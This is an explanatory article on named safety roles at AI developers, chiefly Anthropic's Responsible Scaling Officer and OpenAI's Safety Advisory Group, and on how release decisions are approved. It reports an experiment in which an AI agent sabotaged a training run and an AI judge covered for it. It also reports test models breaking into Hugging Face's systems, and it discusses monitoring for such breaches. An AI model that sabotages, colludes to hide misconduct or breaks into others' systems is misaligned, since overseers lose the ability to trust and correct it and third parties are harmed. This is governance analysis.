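# Responsible Scaling Officers and Other Named Safety Roles at AI Developers

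## Why developers name someone responsible for safety decisions

A named safety role is a post, committee or trust that an AI developer publicly makes responsible for decisions about severe risks from its models, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out cyberattacks on its own. The best-known examples are the Responsible Scaling Officer, a single member of staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit board at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Some holders of these roles can stop a model's release, while others can only advise the people who can.

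Developers have a reason to create named safety roles because many people handle a release. Specialists called evaluators test the model for dangerous abilities, and security staff assess whether a thief could copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Lawyers, executives and sometimes the board then review the release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes a typical policy from Amazon. If a model tests above a danger threshold, the testing team reports this to the senior vice president whose team built the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel, and senior leaders later decide whether to launch. Each of these five parties can easily assume that another has examined the risk closely. Psychologists use the term "diffusion of responsibility" for people's tendency to feel less bound to act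 when others share the duty.

*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 25 product managers, who steer software products from plan to launch, and a survey of 303 people in product jobs. Some interviewees, usually at larger and more specialised companies, did little about responsible AI because they believed other teams were handling it. One said of the approvals before a launch, "I guess I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". Most participants use other companies' models or build on them, so the study only hints at what could happen inside a frontier developer.

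### What extra reviewers are worth

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model has one serious flaw and a careful reviewer has an 80% chance of catching it. Three such reviewers working independently would all miss it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%. If each reviewer relaxes because the other two are there, and their chance of catching the flaw falls to 40%, all three would miss it with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, or 21.6%. That is slightly worse than having a single reviewer who stays careful because nobody else is checking, and who would miss the flaw 20% of the time.

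The example assumes a big drop in effort. Three reviewers together catch more flaws than the single careful one as long as each still catches a little over 41%, so adding reviewers makes the review worse only if each person's effort falls by about half or more.

Even if nobody slacks, it is optimistic to assume that reviewers are independent. Reviewers at one company mostly read the same test results, and none of them will find a flaw that the tests cannot reveal. Suppose one flaw in ten is of this kind, and each reviewer still catches 80% of all flaws. Three reviewers together then miss about 10%, more than twelve times the 0.8% they would miss if they were independent. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) concludes that a second reviewer needs a different task or independent information. It cites simulated experiments at Anthropic in which an AI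 agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed, and an AI judge that read the record declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection.

The evidence on whether people check less carefully when someone else is also checking is mixed, and most of it comes from outside AI. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews research on social loafing, which means putting less effort into a task in a team than alone. In one study, people supervising an automated chemical plant in pairs cut back so far that the pair together checked no more than one person working alone. In another, the second reader of a document spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable colleague had gone first. Cymek also ran two experiments in which people searched images for rare targets. In each, about 20 people worked alone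 and 40 worked in pairs, one after the other. The second inspectors searched for significantly less time when they could see the first inspector's marks, but did not cut back when the marks were hidden. In both experiments, the pairs still found more targets than the individuals.

In hospitals, for example, two nurses often check a medicine before a patient gets it. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with a double check and 2.98 with a single one. The researchers who ran it doubted that so small a difference mattered to patients. The second nurse's signature is also weak proof of a second look, since staff can complete and document a check without making an independent one, as the systematic review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* warns.

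So extra reviewers usually help, but by less than the multiplication suggests. Cymek reports that loafing is associated with work in which nobody can identify or judge individual contributions. The argument for naming one person as responsible for a decision is that it makes at least that person's contribution identifiable and open to judgment.

However, naming a safety officer may lead other staff to take less responsibility for safety. The product managers whom Smith and colleagues interviewed often assumed that a dedicated ethics or compliance unit was handling the problem. A named role therefore makes most sense in addition to the other reviews, with evaluators and security staff still accountable for their own part. None of these studies took place at a frontier AI developer, and it is unknown whether this effect would outweigh the benefits of a named role there.

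### Responsibility, accountability and authority

Responsibility means having the task, accountability means having to answer for the result, and authority means being able to decide, though people often use the three words interchangeably.

A safety officer at an imaginary developer is responsible for making sure the company tests each model properly. If a released model does serious harm, she has to explain it to the board, so she is also accountable. But the chief executive approves releases, and he can do so over her objection. She has no authority over the decision the public cares about most, and people outside the company can't tell that from her title.

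At worst, a named safety officer becomes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Like the front of a car that crumples to absorb the force of a crash, the person absorbs the blame for a failure without having had the authority or information to prevent it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the term to a loan company employee who reviews 300 proposals a day from an AI agent and approves freezing customers' accounts. According to the book, the company is still legally responsible for the frozen accounts, although no court has yet divided liability in such a case. A developer could unintentionally put a safety officer in the same position by announcing the post but leaving the decisions with whoever made them before.

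Authority requires more than the right to say no. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in products built on language models, defines override authority as the formal right to refuse, modify or replace what a system produces. It notes that this right depends on the reviewer's capacity and expertise and on the institution's willingness to bear the cost of an override. Without these, review becomes a formality. The same must hold for someone who reviews whole models, where much more money is at stake.

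Outsiders also often misjudge who has authority. Earlier research described product managers as gatekeepers because the engineers and ethicists around them saw them that way. The managers in Smith and colleagues' study saw themselves as guardrails, upholding standards that more senior people had set. One said that promotions depend on shipping products, which suggests that managers will rarely hold one back. In the survey, respondents who reported leadership commitment had roughly two to four times the odds of adopting each responsible AI practice. This is a correlation in self-reported data, but it fits the idea that employees act when their superiors support it.

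### Safety frameworks and the first named role

Developers usually set out these roles in a safety framework, a published policy on how the company assesses severe risks from its models and what it does about them. In most frameworks, the developer picks a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice real help in making a known biological weapon, sets a threshold for it, and tests new models against that threshold at stated times. A model that crosses the threshold needs stronger protection against theft and misuse. If that protection is not ready, the developer holds back the release or, in some frameworks, stops development.

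METR introduced the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, and by December 2025 it counted twelve companies with such a policy. All twelve policies address accountability, but on METR's reading only nine set conditions for halting a deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. The policy of Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells to businesses, sets neither on that reading, although Cohere's chief executive has delegated the final say on whether a product is ready to its chief scientist.

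Anthropic published the first framework, which also included the first named role. In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, training effort adjusted for improvements in method) and every three months. If a test result crossed a threshold and the matching protections were missing, Anthropic would pause training and determine whether the test had been too cautious. The protocol did not specify who would make that judgement, but it required a revised policy before training could resume on the basis of new tests, and the board had to approve any revision.

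The seventh of the policy's eight procedural commitments created the Responsible Scaling Officer, a "designated member of staff" who would make sure that the company carried out its commitments properly. The officer would send a quarterly report, noting any deficiencies, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside Anthropic's management with governance powers over the company. The commitment did not give the officer power to stop a release or a training run, though later versions of the policy gave the officer a part in decisions.

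Other developers took on a similar duty in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Four more have joined since. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. In the sixth commitment, as recorded in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024), they promised to develop and keep reviewing "internal accountability and governance frameworks", including by "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources".

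The sixth commitment covers two of the three ideas and adds resources, which many job descriptions omit, but it leaves out authority. A company can meet it with an officer who only writes reports, or with no single officer at all, since it names no post. It also doesn't specify who inside the company would decide, in the extreme case, not to deploy a model. The commitments are voluntary, and each company may change its approach if it publicly explains the change.

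Companies have used their freedom to change their safety policies. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy up to May 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund write that the February 2026 version dropped the implied promise to pause if protections were not ready. They also count safety frameworks among the foundations of newer laws, including California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act. The Act's Code of Practice calls for developers to assign responsibility for risk at every level of the company.

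### Six questions to ask of any role

A title does not settle how much power its holder has. The answers to six questions come much closer.

1. Who appoints and removes the holder? An officer whom the chief executive can dismiss will think twice before blocking the chief executive's launch.

2. Which decisions must pass through the role? Public release is the obvious one. Others are the start or continuation of training, the use of a new model inside the company, and changes to the safety framework itself. The last matters more than it seems to, because a person who guards a rule has little to guard once someone else has rewritten it.

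3. Is consent required, or only consultation? An approval right makes a decision invalid without the holder's consent. A right to be consulted or informed does not. Anthropic's first policy had both in one sentence: changes needed the approval of the board, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board could refuse a change, and the trust could only object to it.

4. What staff, information and budget does it have? A holder who sees only a summary from the team that wants to launch is in the position of the third reviewer in the calculation above, reading the same results as everyone else. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals.

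5. What happens if it is overruled? The company might have to record the reasons, tell the board or notify a regulator. It might have to do nothing.

6. Who outside the company can tell? An approval right that nobody can observe from outside rests on trust. Williams and Freund raise this about Anthropic's current arrangements, under which the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact from its reports, with independent review only in narrow circumstances.

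## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

The Responsible Scaling Officer originally monitored Anthropic's policy, but now the officer and the chief executive together approve decisions about developing and releasing models. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the rule that required the two of them to stop when protections were not ready, which left the officer with fewer firm rules to enforce.

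Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, makes the officer responsible for implementing the policy. Anthropic lists six duties and notes that there may be others:

1. Propose updates to the policy as needed.
2. Approve relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model, based on the company's risk assessments.
3. Review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy.
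4. Oversee how the company implements the policy, including whether the work gets sufficient resources.
5. Receive and address reports that the company may have broken the policy.
6. Make judgement calls on how to interpret and apply the policy.

Only development and deployment decisions clearly require the officer's approval. If a cloud company wanted to run Claude on its own servers with weaker monitoring than Anthropic uses, for example, the officer would have to review the contract and would presumably object, but Anthropic does not state that an objection would block the deal.

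The duty to oversee resources is also hard to enforce, because version 3.4 only requires them to be "sufficient" and the officer has to argue about what that means. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic expected its security standard for more dangerous models to take up roughly 5–10% of employees, so an officer at a company of 2,000 people could have counted the security staff and complained if there were fewer than 100.

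Interpreting the policy gives the officer more influence than it might seem, because many of the important conditions require judgement. For example, Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than earlier ones, and somebody has to decide which models meet that description.

### How a Risk Report gets approved

The main document the officer formally approves is the Risk Report, a published assessment of how dangerous Anthropic's models are, what the company does about it, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. Each report covers every model that was publicly available on a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers models used internally if they pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating research than the models in earlier reports.

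Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and write the draft. For example, the first part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) presents an eight-claim argument about misalignment, which means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. One claim is that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", so they would struggle to do harm unnoticed. Another is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not detected is "very unlikely". If a model did have it, Anthropic rates the catastrophic harm as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

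Colleagues then look for weak methods, gaps and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The August report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. That review can hardly count as an independent opinion, since the assessment is of Claude models.

The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the officer for final review and approval. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and decide on any development or deployment plans that depend on it. They have no set threshold for adequacy. With the August report, they had to judge whether the evidence supported "very unlikely", and whether "somewhat likely" was good enough.

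After approving a report, they must promptly send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decision and the internal comments. Normally, neither body has to agree.

The exception is when marginal risk analysis, the argument that a developer's models add little to the risks other developers' models already pose, plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. The board and the trust must then both explicitly approve the report. For example, testers might find that a new model could help a well-funded team design a pathogen, even with Anthropic's safeguards on. The chief executive and the officer would need both approvals to release it on the grounds that two rival models already give the same help, but not if they concluded that the safeguards were strong enough.

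Anthropic does not specify who decides whether the comparison with rivals played a "major" role. Because the officer's duties include interpreting the policy, the officer and the chief executive may in effect decide whether they need anyone else's approval. The board and the trust would still receive the report afterwards and could check the reasoning. At least 200 employees also see the unredacted version. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance saw it, but Anthropic narrowed the group because some of the information is highly sensitive and the company is growing.

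Risk Reports also do not come out with each new model. If Anthropic publishes a report in August and finishes a much more capable model in October, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks when it releases the model, but it does not promise to put this analysis through the same internal feedback, joint approval and notice to the board. The officer's general duty to approve deployments still applies. If Anthropic uses a model only internally, it must explain in the next Risk Report how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. By then, the model may have been in use for months.

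### If the chief executive and the officer disagree

An approval right only makes a difference when the holder wants to refuse, and Anthropic has not set out what happens then.

The natural reading is that both the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) must approve the report. They receive it for "final review and approval", and Anthropic contrasts cases where the board and the trust must also approve with approval by "just the CEO and RSO". If so, the report is not approved if the RSO refuses, and the plans that depend on it should wait. But one could also read the two as a single decision-making unit in which the CEO has the last word, as CEOs usually do.

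Anthropic has no tie-break for this situation and no rule that sends the dispute to the board. The duty to inform the board and the trust begins once the two have approved a report, so a refusal alone doesn't trigger it. An officer could still tell a director.

Anthropic also doesn't state who appoints the officer, who can remove them, or on what grounds. If the chief executive can do both, he might be able to get around an officer's refusal by appointing someone else. Anthropic could fix this fairly easily by sending disagreements between the two to the board, with both positions in writing, and by requiring the board's consent to any change of officer.

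The officer has one useful power that does not depend on the chief executive. When a Risk Report covers a model that can automate AI research, Anthropic must get an external review of the full report if the public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would need. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each make that judgement alone. An officer who lost an argument in private could therefore bring in outside experts, who need the trust's approval and are free to criticise Anthropic in public.

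However, the reviewers have 30 days to comment after receiving the report, so their criticism could come too late to affect a release. This power also depends on Anthropic first concluding that the model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research.

### The holders and their other jobs

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief technology officer, was the Responsible Scaling Officer until October 2024. Jared Kaplan, also a co-founder and the chief science officer, succeeded him, according to the announcement *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.4 of the policy doesn't name the holder. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted the chief science officer among those who can veto big advances in capability, which suggests that Kaplan still held the post in April 2026.

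Both men came to the post from Anthropic's technical leadership, and Anthropic does not require the officer to be independent of research. A chief science officer who decides whether to release a model is partly judging his own side's work, and a refusal would delay that work. This overlap also bears on whether the post meets European rules that separate oversight from running the business.

There is a good argument for choosing someone like Kaplan anyway. A compliance specialist might find the test results harder to follow, and a junior employee would find it harder to refuse the chief executive. Kaplan is also much harder to push aside than an ordinary employee. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to sell shares to the public, states that the seven co-founders will control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, however,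 elects most of the directors. Kaplan's influence is personal, so an officer from outside the founding group would have the same duties but much less of it.

### From monitor to joint decision-maker

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.0, 2024) expanded the officer's duties beyond monitoring and quarterly reports. It also restated the central promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 changed some danger thresholds and a footnote on security, but Anthropic records no change to the officer's role in either. The text of version 2.2 is therefore a fairly good guide to the duties added in 2024.

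Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to show that a new model was well below the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Staff set out the evidence in a Capability Report, and the chief executive and the officer decided whether it was convincing. If it wasn't, Anthropic had to treat the model as dangerous and apply stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The chief executive and the officer then used a Safeguards Report to decide whether these protections met the standard.

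If the protections were not ready, Anthropic had to limit deployment, and it had to pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security met the standard. The chief executive and the officer could approve quicker interim measures, such as blocking some of the model's answers, if these gave the same level of assurance. If no interim measures could do so, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights. The policy set out these steps for when the officer and the chief executive concluded that the evidence did not meet the standard, but it relied on them to make that judgment honestly.

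If a model fell just below a threshold, the officer could also decide alone to allow less than the usual fourfold increase in effective compute, perhaps only a doubling, until the ASL-3 measures were in place.

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The changes it has recorded since then do not change the officer's duties, so comparing version 2.2 with version 3.4 shows how the rewrite affected the role.

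The officer was previously responsible for "reducing catastrophic risk", mainly by making sure that Anthropic designed and implemented the policy well. The officer's job is now to implement the policy, and they can no longer limit training on their own. The chief executive and the officer previously had to tell the board and the trust about a decision to deploy before acting on it, but now they only have to notify them promptly after approving a Risk Report.

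A small change in wording also weakens the point of having a named officer. Version 2.2 made it the officer's duty to tell the board promptly about any breach that posed a material risk. In version 3.4 Anthropic writes "we will promptly notify the Board", so the duty now belongs to the company as a whole. If the notice never came, it would be harder to identify who had failed to send it.

### What the officer can still enforce

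Version 3.4 commits Anthropic to delaying its own work in two situations that depend on what competitors do. Both situations concern "highly capable" models, which cross the threshold for automating AI research.

A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because AI is doing the research, and seems likely to speed up further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms would each normally triple in a year, the combined gain would be 9 times (3 × 3), and at double the pace it would be 81 times (9 × 9). Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools only kept progress from slowing down.

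The first situation is a clear lead, in which Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

The second situation is one in which Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument for its safety. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it can. Anthropic makes a weaker promise for cases where a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. It will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

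Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and a rival with poor safeguards is three months behind. Neither promise to delay would apply, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all its competitors are careful. Such a close race is plausible, and the officer would have no rule requiring a pause.

Version 3.1 clarifies that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and version 3.4 adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases that the commitments do not cover. So the officer can still refuse to approve a model, but has to show that the benefits do not justify the risks. Under version 2.2, showing that the protections were missing would have been enough.

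Some of the remaining commitments are easier to check. The officer can insist that Anthropic publish its Risk Reports on time and acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. The company must maintain any safeguard a report describes or report the change. It also promises to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections against helping people make known chemical and biological weapons. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a plan for improving its protections, sets public goals that the company explicitly does not treat as hard commitments.

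### The argument over the pause

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, one that developers could solve together but not alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026) reports that Kaplan told Time magazine the company didn't feel that "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes has not yet arisen.

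A pause by one developer can reduce the total risk even if its rivals carry on, so their carrying on is not enough to support this argument. Suppose, hypothetically, that five developers each have an independent 1% risk of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The total risk is about 4.9%. If one of them pauses, it falls to about 3.9%, a reduction of about a fifth. A pause fails to help only if it makes the other developers more dangerous or if the risk moves elsewhere.

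If Anthropic paused, the risk of misuse may well move to its rivals, because someone who wants help with a weapon can switch from Claude to another model. But part of the misalignment risk is that a model sabotages research inside Anthropic, and a pause would reduce that risk whatever rivals did. The case for dropping the unilateral promise is therefore weaker for misalignment than for misuse, unless the pause would make rivals more dangerous.

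Critics also object that Anthropic broke a promise people had relied on. In an earlier post under the same title, Mowshowitz argues that the way the company broke its promises makes future trust and coordination harder, both between AI companies and with governments. He credits Anthropic with admitting the change openly and in advance. He also reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake from the start and that aspirational goals work better.

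By Anthropic's own account, as Mowshowitz summarises it, the old policy led to stronger safeguards and pushed OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. But it did not produce agreement on how much risk particular models posed, especially in biology. Strict thresholds work badly if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed them. This uncertainty also affects the new approach, since the chief executive and the officer now have to weigh the same unclear risks against the benefits.

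Mowshowitz regards version 3.0 as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time, so relying on it means trusting the company. He still counts the vetoes held by the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust among the most important commitments. He also cites Peter Wildeford's argument that Anthropic should, while it is ahead, at least follow the rules it recommends to the whole industry. Wildeford thinks that if it does not, its experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed. Anthropic's commitment for when it has a clear lead partly meets this standard, but it covers only highly capable models.

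The dispute was still going in late 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz describes how Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's policy positions, listed the loss of the unilateral commitments among the reasons to doubt it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, replied with a list of choices that Anthropic had made to its own disadvantage, including its support for California's SB 53 and its delay of a model called Mythos. These examples are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a disadvantage for the sake of safety, but outsiders can't use them to predict when it will do so again, as they could with a rule.

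### Who checks the officer

The officer receives reports that Anthropic has broken the policy the officer implements, so some reports will be complaints about the officer's own work. Staff must therefore be able to send reports to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. They can submit reports anonymously or under their own names. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

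An engineer who notices that a worrying test result has disappeared from a draft Risk Report can tell the officer if she thinks it was an oversight. If she suspects that the officer ordered the deletion, her report must reach a director. Version 3.4 doesn't guarantee this for reports about the chief executive, who approves the same documents. The board would still learn of the complaint eventually, because Anthropic gives it quarterly updates on all reports, including unfounded ones.

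Anthropic promises to investigate each report promptly and to protect the person who made it from retaliation. It must promptly notify the board of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, but it does not have to tell the public. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company, to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. In February 2026 Anthropic added a way for staff to ask informally about a possible breach, which may help people who are unsure whether what they saw counts as one.

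About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside organisation to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could establish that colleagues commented on a Risk Report before the officer approved it and that the board received it afterwards, but does not assess whether the officer was right to approve it. Anthropic does not promise to publish the findings. Criticism of a report's substance has to come from elsewhere. For example, METR questioned the methodology of a Risk Report while affirming that the risk was low, according to Mowshowitz.

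In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed four shortfalls that it found in a procedural review of its first year under the policy. It had finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of autonomous abilities without updating the policy, although an ambiguous clause may have required an update. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The tests in one area were not designed to show that a model would stay safe through a sixfold increase in effective compute, the margin specified in the policy.

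The missing techniques matter more than the missed deadline that attracted attention, because testing without them can make a model look safer than it is. With one of them, best-of-N, testers let the model try several times and keep the best answer. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of attempts, it has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and a patient attacker would try that many times. Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk, and nobody outside the company had an obvious way to check.

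Anthropic responded by tracking its compliance more closely and by loosening the rules. It extended the testing interval from three months to six, saying the shorter deadline led to rushed tests, and it dropped the fixed sixfold margin because it could not measure it reliably. Both reasons are plausible, but the officer responsible for compliance also helps propose changes to the policy, and so can help remove a requirement the company has missed.

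## Executive safety roles at other developers

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether to release a model. Senior staff advise him, but their approval is not required, unlike that of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Google DeepMind leaves such decisions to internal councils, Microsoft to executive officers, and Meta to a "leadership team" whose members it does not name. xAI puts staff members in charge of particular risks.

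### How a model passes through OpenAI's process

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three AI abilities that could lead to such harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research.

Each ability has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended computer systems. OpenAI must have adequate protections in place before it releases such a model. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger, for example by devising and carrying out novel attacks on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal. OpenAI must have protections in place for a Critical model even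 during development.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, oversees the process. The company created the group in its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, to help its leadership and board prepare for safety decisions.

Suppose OpenAI has trained a coding model that might be good at hacking. Under version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, it would go through five steps:

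1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, so that refusals do not hide what it can do. For each test, OpenAI has set in advance a score that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold.
2. The advisory group receives the results in a Capabilities Report. It can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold or that it has not. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model, or tests by an outside organisation.
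3. If the model is High, staff write a Safeguards Report. They set out how the model could cause severe harm, how well each protection works and how much risk remains.
4. The group judges whether the protections are good enough. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger protections or a narrower release, perhaps only to security companies that OpenAI has vetted.
5. The recommendation goes to leadership, meaning "the CEO or a person designated by them", who accepts or rejects it and decides whether to release the model.

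The group has most influence in the second step, because the threshold a model has crossed determines which protections it needs. The thresholds' wording leaves considerable room for judgement. For example, a model can be Critical in hacking if it finds and exploits previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. After OpenAI's models broke into another company in July 2026, an expert quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) said it was unclear whether the flaws they had exploited met that requirement.

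The standard for releasing a High model is just as open-ended. Protections must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI gives no figure for what is sufficient. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch considers version 2 clearly better than the first. But it points out that OpenAI does not say how confident it must be that the protections work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

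### What the advisory group cannot do

The group can't hold up a launch. OpenAI states that leadership can decide without the group's participation and that the group has no ability to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the members for one-year terms, so it might not reappoint a member who often advised against releases. It also chooses the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. The group must try to keep the actions it recommends "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

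If the chief executive released the coding model against the group's advice, employees could find out more easily than the public. OpenAI documents the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for a major release, but not the group's recommendation. The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can review the decision, but OpenAI does not promise to tell the committee when leadership rejects a recommendation.

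There is a reasonable case for keeping the group advisory. One person is accountable for the decision, and a few advisers who want one more test can't stall a launch. But the chief executive also has to bring in revenue and keep up with competitors. Advice is likely to sway him when he is undecided, and much less likely to when he has a strong commercial reason to launch, which is when a check would be most useful.

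He also has authority over changes to the framework. The advisory group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. In principle, he could remove a requirement that blocked a release, though the board could reverse him.

OpenAI also allows itself to weaken its protections if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, then conclude that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI doesn't require the consent of anyone outside management.

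### What changed after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said it would take its review of the incident to the Safety and Security Committee and the advisory group. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model.

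In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the document before it had one. It also wrote that it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified protections that met a Critical standard. OpenAI had not published the update when the Astra results came in.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by 18 August OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework. OpenAI's statement that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), says of the framework only that the company "will evolve" it to cover training as well as deployment. The statement describes new technical controls but doesn't change who approves a release or what the advisory group can do.

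One of OpenAI's new controls gives staff below the chief executive some power to stop work. Automated monitors now cover all training and testing in which a sufficiently capable model uses tools. They page the safety, security and research teams if they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

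At OpenAI, doubt about an alarm is supposed to lead to a pause, whereas leadership can go ahead with a release despite the advisory group's doubts. However, the company pages three teams about an alarm and names no individual, so each team might wait for another to act. It also doesn't specify who can restart the activity or whether an executive can overrule the pause.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. Under the framework, leadership decides how much to spend on protections, so the staff who rely on the monitors depend on the chief executive to keep funding them.

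Outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI followed its own rule on halting development. It paused some training for two weeks and kept many Astra tasks on hold, but let others continue under its strictest controls. That would be consistent with the framework if those controls meet a Critical standard. OpenAI has not said whether they do, who judged them sufficient, or what the advisory group recommended.

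### The Head of Preparedness

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't mention the Head of Preparedness, who leads the company's work on severe risks and whose title sounds like the closest match to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Apart from the chief executive and the advisory group, the only executive with a part in running the framework's process is an unnamed "safety organization leader", who helps the group oversee it.

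The post does appear in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how it complies with Californian and European rules. The Head of Preparedness is one of several people and groups who may propose changes to it, along with the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel. OpenAI's lawyers oversee the changes. This right to propose changes is much weaker than the power to stop a launch. The holder may well sit on the advisory group, but the *Preparedness Framework* doesn't list its members.

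OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in 2023 under Aleksander Madry of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and later moved him to work on AI reasoning, according to Mint's *Things to move fast*. The Hans India's *OpenAI Appoints Dylan Scandinaro as Head of Preparedness to Strengthen AI Safety* dates the move to mid-2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, then gave up the role in the spring of 2025. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reported this on the day OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework.

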